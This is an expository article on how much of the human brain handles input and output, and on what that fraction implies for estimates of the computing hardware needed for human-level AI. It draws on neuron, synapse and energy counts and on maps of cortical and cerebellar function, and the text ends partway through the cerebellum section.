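# How much of the brain serves input and output, and what that means for the hardware needed for human-level AI

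## What the question is and how the share enters a hardware estimate

People who forecast AI often estimate how much computing a human brain does, then ask when hardware of that power will exist or become cheap. But a brain also interprets light and sound, keeps the body upright, moves the hands and eyes, and controls breathing. A machine that writes software or answers letters has to do little of this. Some forecasters therefore expect it to need much less hardware than matching a whole brain would take, because they think most of the brain handles the senses and movement. Others think the saving is small, or that thinking is too entangled with sensing and movement for anyone to estimate it.

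The argument for a large hardware saving dates from the beginnings of AI. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits (bits), and he favored the lower values. He believed that only a very small fraction of this storage was used for the higher types of thinking and that most of it probably held visual impressions. He would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits to play the game satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits and the storage of the computer then running at Manchester at about 165,000 bits.

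Turing gave no ratio, but his figures imply one. If the brain stores 10^10 bits and the game needs no more than 10^9, the game calls on at most a tenth of the store. Had he preferred the top of the range, 10^15, the fraction would have been one in a million. Either way it was a guess. He cited no evidence about visual memories, and he opened that part of the paper by admitting that he had no very convincing positive arguments. The proviso about the blind man also carries some weight. A sighted opponent can talk about what things look like, and a machine with no store of visual impressions might give itself away. A blind opponent presumably has much less of that advantage. (The language models that eventually played the game well store far more than 10^9 bits.)

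He had made a similar argument three years earlier, with a smaller number because the task was narrower. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society, Turing (1947) put the brain's memory at about 10^10 bits, again mostly taken up with visual impressions and other "comparatively wasteful" uses. He hoped to make real progress in a limited field such as chess with a few million bits, or a few ten-thousandths of that total.

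The total is at least as uncertain as the fraction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a preprint on the computing capacity of civilisations, uses a round 10^15 bytes for the brain's storage, which is eight times Turing's highest value. This figure is an assumption to the nearest factor of ten, not a measurement.

Most later estimates also measure speed rather than storage. Turing thought speed was no obstacle, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) counts floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). These operations are additions, multiplications and the like on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. He grants that memory, and the rate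 at which a machine can move data in and out of it, matter just as much in practice. A part of the brain may account for different shares of its storage and its computation, so applying Turing's tenth to a figure in FLOP/s requires a further argument.

### The parts of the brain

Turing did not say where in the brain his small fraction was. Later writers have tried to locate it, and their arguments use a few anatomical terms.

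A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It fires brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a long fibre whose branches end close to other neurons, at junctions called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect differs from synapse to synapse and changes with experience, which is why neuroscientists studying how the brain learns look first at synapses. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.

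The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain's two hemispheres, a few millimetres thick. Its sensory areas receive signals from the eyes, ears, skin and other sense organs. The best studied of these areas is the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. The motor cortex, a strip across the top and sides, sends commands towards the spinal cord and muscles. Association cortex is the cortex outside the areas that anatomists class as primarily sensory or motor. Researchers link it to functions including planning, language and memory, and most writers who look for the thinking part of the brain start there.

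The cerebellum, a tightly folded structure with a very large number of small neurons, sits below the back of the hemispheres. People with damage to it walk unsteadily and overshoot when they reach for things, so textbooks long described it as an organ of coordination. Researchers still dispute whether it also contributes to thought. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It keeps breathing and heartbeat going, controls reflexes such as swallowing, and carries signals between the brain and the body below the neck.

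### Which processing counts

To get from anatomy to a number, an estimator needs a partition, which is a rule that assigns each piece of tissue or activity either to sensing and movement or to the rest. The input/output share is the fraction assigned to sensing and movement, and the core share is the fraction that remains for reasoning, planning, language and memory. Both shares can depend heavily on the unit of measurement, which may be volume, neurons, synapses, energy, cortical surface or computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer work, compares the whole brain with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one counts mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy.

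Some writers call the core share the "information-processing share", which is misleading because sensory and motor tissue process information too. Carlsmith points out that even the retina, where visual input enters the nervous system, can anticipate motion, signal the absence of something expected, and adapt to changes in light. The visual cortex takes part in motor processing, prediction and learning as well as object recognition. There is also no standard definition of information processing. The neuroscience and cognitive science texts that Carlsmith consulted give no criteria for when a physical system counts as processing information.

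Two people can agree on every fact about the visual cortex and still report different core shares. One assigns it to input because signals from the eyes drive most of its activity. The other assigns some of it to the core because they count working out the layout of a room from two flat images as a kind of inference. An experiment could reveal more about what the tissue does, but it could not settle how to classify it, because that depends on which processing an AI would have to match, and hence on what the AI is for.

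### Two formulas

Shares enter hardware estimates in two ways. In the first, scaling up from a part, the estimator picks a region whose job a computer program already does about as well, notes how much computation the program uses, and divides:

whole brain = computation of the matched program ÷ share of the matched part

Carlsmith calls this the functional method; the roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina. The second, scaling down from the whole, begins with a figure for the entire brain and multiplies:

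hardware needed = core share × whole brain

A recent example is *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which argues that large parts of the brain maintain the body and organise sensing and movement. Leaving them out might cut the compute estimate by an order of magnitude or more, to something like 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s. The paper uses 10^15 FLOP/s as an illustrative figure for a whole human brain, so the core share would be between 1% and 10%.

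One formula divides by the share and the other multiplies by it, so the same error in the share shifts the two estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a program matches some brain region with 10^12 FLOP/s and, separately, that a whole brain does 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Share the estimator assumes | Scaling up: whole brain, from a program at 10^12 FLOP/s | Scaling down: hardware needed, from a whole brain at 10^15 FLOP/s |
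|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^14 FLOP/s |
| 1% | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| 0.1% | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^12 FLOP/s |

If an estimator scales up from the matched part of the brain and puts its share at 1% when the true share is 10%, the estimate of the whole brain's computing power will be ten times too high, and human-level AI will seem further off than the evidence warrants. The same mistake about the core's share, when scaling down from the whole brain, makes the estimate of the hardware needed ten times too low, so human-level AI will seem closer than it should.

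Carlsmith's estimates from the visual cortex show the first effect. He matches an image-recognition network to the part of the brain's capacity that does a comparable job. In his low-end case, that part is 0.1% to 1% of the brain, which gives an estimate of 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. In his high-end case, it is 0.003% to 0.03%, and the estimate is 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The smaller share raises the estimate about thirtyfold. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from a more pessimistic guess about how much bigger the network would have to be to see as well as a person. He calls both inputs "very made-up".

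An estimator can also chain the formulas, but then the errors may compound. Suppose a set of programs reproduces everything the brain does for sensing and movement, and the core is whatever is left. If input/output is half the brain, the core needs as much computation as the programs use. If it is 90%, the core needs only a ninth as much, and if it is 10%, nine times as much. Setting the input/output share too low therefore inflates the estimate for the core. If the true share is half and the estimator uses a quarter, the estimate for the whole brain is twice what it should be, the core's share is three quarters instead of half, and the estimate for the core is three times what it should be.

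Both formulas assume that computation is spread across the brain in proportion to whatever unit the estimator counts. If that unit is neurons, they assume that a neuron in the retina does as much computation, on average, as a neuron in association cortex. There is reason to doubt this, because the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain, changes less with experience and works under its own physical constraints. Carlsmith gives estimates based on the retina little weight partly for these reasons.

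A claim that "most" of the brain serves input and output may also matter less than it sounds. Excluding half the brain lowers the hardware estimate only by a factor of two, while raising the excluded share from 90% to 99% lowers it by a factor of ten. The range Carlsmith finds most plausible for the whole brain, which he builds up from neurons and synapses, is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Given that ten-thousand-fold range, a core share of 50% makes little difference, but a share of 1% would lower the estimate a hundredfold. The disagreement that matters for forecasts is therefore whether the core is a few per cent of the brain or a large part of it.

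### Three targets

How much of the brain one may subtract depends on the goal, and writers on this subject have had at least three in mind.

The most demanding goal is to copy a brain by running a simulation faithful enough to behave as that particular brain would. The copy has to include the visual cortex and the cerebellum, whether or not they do any thinking, so nothing can be subtracted from the hardware estimate. The share also matters much less than the level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the hardware requirements as "radically uncertain", because nobody yet knows how much biology a faithful copy has to include, and cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from the roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. Carlsmith gives the top of the same roadmap's range as 10^43, a figure for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules.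 Even the narrower range spans fifteen orders of magnitude, and a core share of 1% would lower an estimate by only two.

A second goal, which is Carlsmith's, is to match everything a person can do, by any method. He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, and he defines a task as a required relation between inputs and outputs. He excludes consciousness and tasks peculiar to the brain's biology. Where a task needs a body, he counts only the brain's contribution. Driving through traffic and catching a ball still count, so the estimate has to include vision and motor control. Almost the only part it can leave out is the tissue that regulates breathing, heartbeat and similar functions.

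The definition requires only enough hardware to do any one task at a time, so the requirement could fall below the whole-brain figure if no single task uses the whole brain. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he expected that at least some tasks would use most of the brain's resources, and that the brain would perform them about as efficiently as anything could. If he is right, the requirement would be close to the whole-brain figure, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

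Such a figure would show that a given amount of hardware is enough, not that a machine needs that much. Carlsmith compares the problem to pricing a new bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks will do, but a better design might use fewer. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not sufficient, and that a requirement above 10^21 is unlikely. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, an online essay, likewise treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound. The opinions it reports range from Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human-level AI needs ridiculously little computing to a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that was orders of magnitude above the essay's own estimate.

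The core share applies to the third goal, desk work done through text. Turing had this kind of work in mind. He liked the imitation game because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man", and he saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. Carlsmith's definition is broad, but the three sample tasks in his report are also desk work: writing code that solves a complex software problem, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature*, and answering a set of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. A person doing these tasks reads with the eyes and types with the fingers. A computer receives the characters directly, so it needs no counterpart to the tissue that handles those steps, unless that tissue also helps with the reasoning. If much sensory or motor tissue does so, the core share for desk work may well be larger than the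 share of association cortex alone.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, does not subtract the share of the brain that serves input and output. To estimate the computing needed for the hardest tasks, it starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain and raises that by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. It allows two orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. If the core share were a tenth, subtracting the rest would lower the starting estimate by one order of magnitude, well within that margin.

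All these figures concern the hardware that runs a finished system. Training one takes far more. By Carlsmith's numbers, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations per picture took about 10^19 to train. A machine might do desk work without eyes but still have needed something like them to learn. Turing thought a learning machine could do without legs and possibly without eyes, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education can proceed through whatever channel is available. But when he asked which intellectual field machines should start with, he suggested that they could start with a very abstract activity such as chess, or that they could be given the best sense organs money could buy and taught English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought both were worth trying.

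## Counting tissue: volume, neurons, synapses and energy

The cerebellum is about a tenth of the human brain by mass, four fifths by number of neurons, and perhaps a hundredth by number of synapses. Anyone subtracting it from a hardware estimate has to choose one of these measures, and the same is true for every other part of the brain. It therefore helps to know how researchers get the numbers and how far to trust them.

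### Counting cells by dissolving them

Textbooks long stated that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia, the supporting cells that feed and insulate neurons and clear their waste. Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that her laboratory asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 where these figures came from, and none could name an original source. Counting neurons is difficult partly because they are packed far more densely in some places than in others, so extrapolating from a few thin slices to the whole brain can produce a badly wrong total.

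Her laboratory avoided this problem by destroying the tissue. A technician cuts a preserved brain into a few large pieces and grinds each one up in salt water and detergent. *All brains are made of this*, a later paper built on the same counts, explains that the detergent breaks the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei gives the number of cells. The technician shakes the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, counts those in a few small samples under a microscope, and scales the count up to the full volume. A stain that binds to a protein in the nuclei of neurons then shows what fraction of the cells were neurons. Careful sampling of slices gives similar results.

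The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from applying this method to the brains of adult men. The cerebellum holds 69 billion of them. The method also gives 85 billion other cells, or about one supporting cell per neuron instead of ten.

The total neuron counts are still uncertain. Herculano-Houzel notes that some earlier counts of the cortex and cerebellum add up to more than 120 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies of the cortex alone that average about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and within each study some people had around twice as many neurons as others. The cerebellum's share varies less than the totals. The earlier counts gave 101 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 21 to 26 billion in the cortex, so the cerebellum again has about four fifths of the neurons.

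| Part of the brain | Mass | Neurons | Synapses (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter under it | 1,233 g (82%) | 16 billion (19%) | 1–5 × 10^14 (over 90%) |
| Cerebellum | 154 g (10%) | 69 billion (80%) | 0.5–2 × 10^12 (about 1% or less) |
| Everything else, including the brainstem | 121 g (8%) | 1 billion (1%) | perhaps 10^13 (about 5%) |

The masses and neuron counts come from Herculano-Houzel, with the last row found by subtraction. The synapse column is much less reliable, because nobody has counted the synapses of a whole human brain. For the cortex, Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, gives 7 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre and a volume of 475 cubic centimetres, which makes 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. *CLAASIC* (2016), an engineering paper on brain-inspired chips, gives about 7,000 synapses per cortical neuron, which makes 1.1 × 10^14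 for 16 billion neurons. The same paper also gives a density close to Lennie's and a larger cortical volume of 650 cubic centimetres, which together imply 4.7 × 10^14. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the entire brain in *Brain performance in TEPS*. Even the top of that range is slightly below what Lennie's figures imply for the cortex alone.

The entry for "everything else" is based on a guess that these neurons have about as many synapses each as cortical ones. The entry for the cerebellum depends on the shape of its cells.

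### Why neuron counts mislead

Nearly all the neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are tiny and have only four or five input synapses each. For 69 billion cells, that makes about 3.5 × 10^11 synapses. Granule cells send their output mostly to Purkinje cells, which number only about 15 million but receive between ten thousand and a hundred thousand inputs each. That adds between 1.5 × 10^11 and 1.5 × 10^12 synapses. The sum leaves out some less common cell types and could be too low by a factor of a few, but the true number would have to be at least fifty times higher to be close to the cortex's synapse count.

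A cortical neuron has about 7,000 inputs by the lower figure and 17,500 by Lennie's, so it takes between 1,400 and 3,500 granule cells to match the inputs of one cortical neuron. If most of the brain's computation is synapses weighting incoming signals, as many estimates in FLOP/s assume, a granule cell does very little of it. A neuron count treats the two cells as equal. It would also rank an elephant at three times a human. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain.

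Synapses are a better unit than neurons for this purpose, but counting them leaves out how often neurons fire, which cannot be measured in dead tissue. The number of synaptic events (arrivals of a spike at a synapse) depends on both firing rates and the number of connections. Lennie calculates from the available energy that human cortical neurons can average only 0.16 spikes per second, and that only about 1 in 312 can send a strong signal at any moment. If granule cells fire ten times as often as cortical neurons, the cerebellum's share of synaptic events would be closer to a tenth than a hundredth.

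The cortex's share of the brain also depends on what is counted. It has 82% of the brain's mass if one includes the white matter, the bundles of long insulated fibres that run underneath it. Lennie counts only the folded grey sheet, which weighs 475 g, a little under a third of the brain, and calculates that it uses 44% of the brain's energy. The cortex has about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Two writers may therefore quote different figures for the cortex without disagreeing.

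### Wiring and supporting cells

Some people use "information-processing share" to mean the part of the brain that computes, as opposed to the part that carries signals, supplies energy or keeps cells alive. This division does not separate thinking from sensing, because every region contains both parts. The visual cortex and the frontal lobes, for example, both contain fibres, glia and blood vessels.

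Much of the brain's volume is wiring. White matter alone makes up about half, according to *Making BREAD*, a paper on what AI designers could borrow from biology. Grey matter also contains a lot of wiring. By Lennie's figures, a cubic millimetre of cortex holds four kilometres of axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, and 400 metres of dendrite, the branches that receive its inputs. At their average widths, the axons fill about 28% of the space and the dendrites about 25%. The rest is cell bodies, glia, blood vessels and the smaller parts of synapses. The finest blood vessels take up only 1% to 2% of the cortex, according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014).

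It is unclear whether dendrites count as wiring. They carry signals towards the cell body, but they also combine those signals on the way, which looks like computation. If half the brain is white matter and the other half resembles cortex, axons and their insulation take up about 64% of the brain. Including dendrites raises that to roughly 77%.

None of this would let a machine builder leave out much hardware. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay comparing brains with chips, points out that computer chips are also mostly wiring by volume. A machine that did only the brain's thinking would still need wiring to carry signals between its parts.

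### Energy for communication and computation

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide the cortex's energy use between computation and communication. A preprint of the work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, out of the 20 watts usually quoted for the whole brain. Computation would then be less than 3% of the two combined.

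The ratio depends on which uses of energy count as communication and which as computation. In *Brain power*, a commentary published alongside the study, Balasubramanian (2021) defines communication as moving information from place to place without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, and computation as turning inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as using its inputs to estimate or predict some hidden quantity and expressing the result in the time between its spikes. Their figure for computation is the energy used to pump ions (charged atoms) back across the membrane after excitatory inputs have let them through. Their figure for communication covers the energy used to produce spikes, maintain the resting voltage of axons and recycle chemical transmitter.

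They also assume that evolution has pushed neurons towards getting the most information from each unit of energy. One check supports this assumption, because their model neuron is most efficient at about 2,000 successful synaptic transmissions, which is close to the number they derive from data. This match supports their model of the neuron more than how they classify energy use, since one could accept the model and still count some of the energy used by a spike as computation.

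Estimates of the ratio of communication to computation energy have also varied. An earlier version of the same work, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put the ratio at just over 20. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) used a narrower definition of computation and attributed 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication, a ratio of about 50,000.

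Other researchers divide the energy by cell process without trying to identify which processes compute. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*, estimated that in rodents spikes use 47% of signalling energy and the effects on receiving neurons use 34%. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites a later rodent budget that reverses the order, with about 20% for spikes and 50% for the receiving side, excluding the cells' general upkeep. According to *Constancy and trade-offs*, the older calculations probably assumed too low a chance that a spike releases transmitter.

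If computation happens on the receiving side, it uses a third to a half of the signalling energy in these rodent budgets, far more than Levy and Calvert's 3% in people. Human neurons seem to fire less, which may explain part of the gap. In Lennie's budget for the human cortex, spikes and everything they set off use only about 14% of the energy, while resting voltages and general upkeep use most of the rest. About half of that 14% is spent on the receiving side, so computation would use roughly 7% of the total.

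Multiplying a whole-brain estimate in FLOP/s by Levy and Calvert's 3% would be a mistake, because the estimate counts operations and never included the energy the brain uses to send the results around. Computers also use energy for communication. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives an example in which adding two numbers on a chip takes 20 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much. On that evidence, the large amount of energy the brain uses for communication is no reason to expect cheaper hardware. It may be a reason to doubt that FLOP/s is the right measure. AI Impacts proposed instead comparing brains and computers by how many connections they can send signals across per second. It estimated 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 per second for the brain, while the best supercomputer of 2014 reached 2.3 × 10^13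 on a roughly comparable test.

Jamadar (2025) reviewed brain-imaging studies and found that a brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5% more energy than a brain at rest, as Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports. This difference doesn't measure how much of the brain is used for thinking, because a person lying in a scanner with nothing to do still remembers and plans, and the tissue that does this uses energy throughout. Similarly, Lennie cites measurements in which the visual cortex's glucose use rose by about half when people went from darkness to a rich flickering display. The increase was about a third of the visual cortex's total glucose use during the display, but that doesn't mean only a third of the visual cortex is for seeing.

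### What the unit does to an estimate

Suppose we assign the whole cerebellum to input/output, on the assumption that it serves movement, and everything else to the core. The core then has 17 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons (20%), 1,354 g of its 1,508 g mass (90%), and about 99% of its synapses. Scaling a whole-brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s by these shares gives 2 × 10^14, 9 × 10^14 or almost 10^15 FLOP/s for the core. The largest figure is five times the smallest, which is tolerable given how uncertain the whole-brain estimate is.

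Scaling up is more sensitive to the choice of unit. If a program did everything the cerebellum does with 10^12 FLOP/s, the estimate for the whole brain would be about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s by neurons, 10^13 by mass and 10^14 by synapses. These estimates differ by a factor of about eighty only because the unit changes. An estimator who matches a program to a small or unusual piece of tissue should probably consider the unit before the program.

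The choice of unit also determines how much the estimate depends on what the cerebellum does. If half the cerebellum turned out to help with thinking, the core share would rise from 20% to 60% by neurons, but only from 90% to 95% by mass, and it would hardly change by synapses.

Counting neurons and synapses doesn't show what they do. The cerebellum's count would be 69 billion neurons whether they steadied a hand or helped choose a word. The cortex is the larger problem, because it has nearly all the synapses and these counts don't separate its areas. Dividing the cortex between input/output and the core requires evidence of what each area does, from recordings of living brains or from people who have lost part of their brain.

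## Mapping function in the cortex and cerebellum

Roughly half of the human cortex lies in areas that mainly serve sensing and movement, according to the two maps that give a total. This figure depends on what each researcher counts as sensory, and some of the same tissue also appears on lists of thinking areas. In the macaque, the monkey whose brain researchers have studied most closely, the share is about three quarters. Leaving out half of the human cortex would only about halve a hardware estimate.

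### Dividing the cortical surface

Researchers usually compare parts of the cortex by surface area because the cortex is a sheet. In *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex*, Van Essen (2003) assigned each part of the sheet to the function that predominates there. He based his monkey map on many studies that recorded from neurons and traced their connections, and his human map mainly on functional MRI, which uses changes in blood oxygen to show where the brain is active.

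| Main function | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 52% | 27% |
| Touch and other body senses | 10% | 7% |
| Hearing | 3% | 8% |
| Movement | 8% | 7% |
| Smell | 1% | not given |
| Everything else | 25% | 51% |

The senses and movement take up 74% of the cortex in the monkey and 49% in people, but human cortex is about ten times as large. One hemisphere has a surface of 950 square centimetres in Van Essen's human atlas, while Van Essen and Glasser (2018), in *Parcellating Cerebral Cortex*, give 96 for a macaque. Human visual cortex is therefore about five times as large as the monkey's, and "everything else" is about twenty times as large.

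Van Essen assigns each area entirely to its main function, even if it has others. He warns that functions blend near the borders and that his human assignments are provisional. The human atlas shows one person's right hemisphere, and even well-defined visual areas can differ twofold in size between individuals. The 27% figure might also be too low. When he stretched the monkey map to fit the human brain, the monkey's areas for recognising shapes landed well in front of any known human visual area. Either human visual cortex extends further forward than researchers had realised, or the human versions of those areas lie within the territory he had already counted.

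Other publications give similar figures, though they may be based on some of the same data. *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision* puts the visual share of the macaque's cortex at 54%, and *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems* gives about 50% for the macaque and 20% to 30% for humans.

The monkey's visual share includes area 46 because Van Essen based his boundaries on an earlier classification that treats it as visual. Area 46 is in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where many researchers look for planning and working memory (holding information in mind for a few seconds). Treating the monkey's full 74% as tissue that only decodes images and moves limbs would therefore overstate the input/output share.

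At the other extreme, an estimator could count only the primary areas, where signals from the sense organs first reach the cortex. By Van Essen's measurements, primary visual cortex covers 13% of the macaque's cortical surface but only 2.2% of the human one. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* cites a similar human figure, 1.5%, as a share of grey matter. Human visual cortex as a whole is twelve times as large as its primary area, so a hardware estimate scaled up from a program that matches "the visual cortex" can change twelvefold depending on whether the term means the whole or only the primary area.

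### Areas that contain maps

Sereno, Sood and Huang (2022) used a more specific test in *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*. They asked whether an area contains a topological map, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring pitches, body parts or points in the visual field.

To find the visual maps, the researchers scanned volunteers while a wedge-shaped pattern swept around the visual field like the hand of a clock. Where the cortex contains a map, activity peaks first at one end and progressively later towards the other. For hearing, they played filtered recordings of voices that moved up or down in pitch. For touch and movement, the volunteers moved one body part after another, from face to foot. Blood flow responds faster in some regions than in others, so the researchers also ran every sequence backwards and combined the two directions to cancel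 out those differences.

An area passed if it responded in time with the sequence and responses in different parts of it peaked at different moments. In each hemisphere, 117 areas passed: 57 visual, 34 auditory, 20 for the body senses and 6 for movement. Together they cover 47% of the cortex.

This is close to Van Essen's 49%, but the agreement may be partly luck, since the two estimates use different rules. The mapped areas include several in what textbooks call association cortex. Two visual maps and a small auditory one lie in the prefrontal cortex, and another auditory map lies in area 45, part of Broca's area, which has long been associated with speech. The parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, also contains many maps.

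An area that contains a map isn't necessarily purely sensory. Sereno and colleagues acknowledge that their scans can't distinguish a map of where the stimulus is from a map of where the person is attending. Tissue that directs attention would need some record of places, and many people would count directing attention as part of thinking. On that view, 47% is too high. It could also be too low, because the scans would miss very small maps. In owl monkeys, some complete maps of a quarter of the visual field are narrower than the two or three millimetres that a typical scan can resolve.

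Three further experiments suggest that mapped areas take part in more than sensing. In the first, people closed their eyes and imagined finding their way through familiar places, and the researchers subtracted the brain activity measured while they imagined standing still. In the second, people read ordinary text, and the researchers subtracted the activity measured while they looked at an unfamiliar script with the same eye movements. The third compared activity while people viewed a story told in pictures with activity while they viewed scrambled versions of the pictures. In all three, well over half of the remaining activity was in visual and auditory areas that contain maps.

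These tasks favour visual areas. Reading real words involves recognising letters, and following a picture story involves recognising objects, neither of which a machine needs for work that arrives as text. The navigation task is stronger evidence that thinking uses visual areas, because the volunteers had their eyes closed, but imagining a route is an unusually visual kind of thinking. A similar experiment on proving a theorem or drafting a contract would be more relevant to desk work.

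### Looking for a core

The areas left after subtracting sensory and motor areas don't necessarily all serve reasoning. For example, Van Essen's 51% includes cortex that serves emotion. Some researchers have therefore tried to locate the thinking areas directly.

Many of them use a map that Glasser and colleagues published in 2016, in *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* describes how they built it from scans of 210 healthy young adults. They drew borders where several properties of the cortex changed sharply: its thickness, its content of myelin (the fatty insulation around nerve fibres), its connections and its activity during tasks. This gave 180 areas in each hemisphere, 83 of which earlier researchers had described. The borders don't show whether an area is sensory, so someone has to label the areas before the map can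 be used to calculate an input/output share.

Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, used these areas to locate the multiple-demand network, a set of regions that become more active in many kinds of difficult task. They analysed scans of 449 people and made three comparisons:

- remembering whether a picture matched the one shown two pictures earlier, against watching for a fixed target
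- working out how one pair of shapes differed and whether another pair differed in the same way, against a simple match
- doing spoken arithmetic, against listening to a story and answering a question about it.

Twenty-seven areas were more active in the more demanding task in all three comparisons. Ten of these formed a core that responded most strongly, and the other 17 mostly surrounded it. The arithmetic problems came through headphones and the other materials were visual, so a preference for one sense can't explain the overlap.

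The 27 areas are 15% of the 180, and the ten strongest are about 6%. Their shares of the surface could be quite different, because cortical areas vary greatly in size, by more than a hundredfold in the macaque according to Van Essen and Glasser. Subtracting activity in one version of a task from activity in the other also misses any area that is equally active in both. Comparing arithmetic with following a story removes areas that respond more to the story, which takes a good deal of language and memory to follow. Assem and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing two of the easy tasks with staring at a cross. Nine of the ten core areas were already active in both easy tasks, as were visual and motor regions.

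When people are resting, activity in the ten core areas also rises and falls together more closely than activity in the surrounding 17, and on average it has almost no correlation with activity in the rest of the cortex. This is some of the best evidence for a distinct thinking system, though the average can also be near zero because positive and negative correlations with particular areas cancel out.

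The outer part of the network is less separate from the senses. It includes two parietal areas, LIPd and MIP, and Van Essen lists areas with the same names among the macaque's visual areas. It also includes AIP, and Sereno and colleagues found a map of the body in an area of that name. In the frontal lobe, the human area 46 lies between two of the ten core areas, while Van Essen's monkey map treats area 46 as visual. Areas with the same name aren't always equivalent across species or maps, but these matches suggest that adding separately published sensory and cognitive shares would count some cortex twice.

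Multiple-demand areas contribute little to understanding sentences. Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have shown that this depends mostly on another network, in the frontal and temporal lobes and usually on the left. This network responds to sentences whether people read or hear them, and much less to arithmetic or logic puzzles. Neither network alone could therefore supply the core for desk work, so a hardware estimate for a machine that drafts legal opinions, for example, would have to include counterparts to both.

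Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map, which divides the human cortex into 47 areas, allows a crude estimate of the size of the language areas. The classical speech regions, Broca's and Wernicke's areas, take up about three of the 47, or 6%. The true share could easily be half or twice as much, because Brodmann's areas are unequal in size and Fedorenko's network doesn't coincide with the classical regions.

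Adding 6% for language to 15% for the multiple-demand network gives a narrow core of about a fifth of the cortex, compared with a broad core of 51% in Van Essen's map. If a whole brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, nearly all of it in the cortex and spread evenly over the surface, the narrow core needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s and the broad one about 5 × 10^14. The narrow figure is probably too low for desk work, because it leaves out most of the cortex involved in remembering facts and events. The broad figure may be too high, because a machine might not need the tissue that serves emotion. The two figures differ by a factor of about two and a half, which is a small uncertainty for this subject.

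### The cerebellum

The cortex of the cerebellum is also a folded sheet. In *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area*, Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2020) found that, unfolded, it has almost 80% of the surface area of the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cerebral cortex. If the whole cerebellum is used for movement, as the older view holds, a large part of the brain's folded surface serves input/output.

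Randy Buckner and colleagues challenged that view in *The organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* (2011). They scanned people at rest and matched each part of the cerebellum to the cortical network whose activity it followed most closely. Some parts followed the cortical areas for movement and touch and formed maps of the body, but most of the cerebellum followed networks in association cortex. Networks that were larger in the cortex also tended to take up more of the cerebellum.

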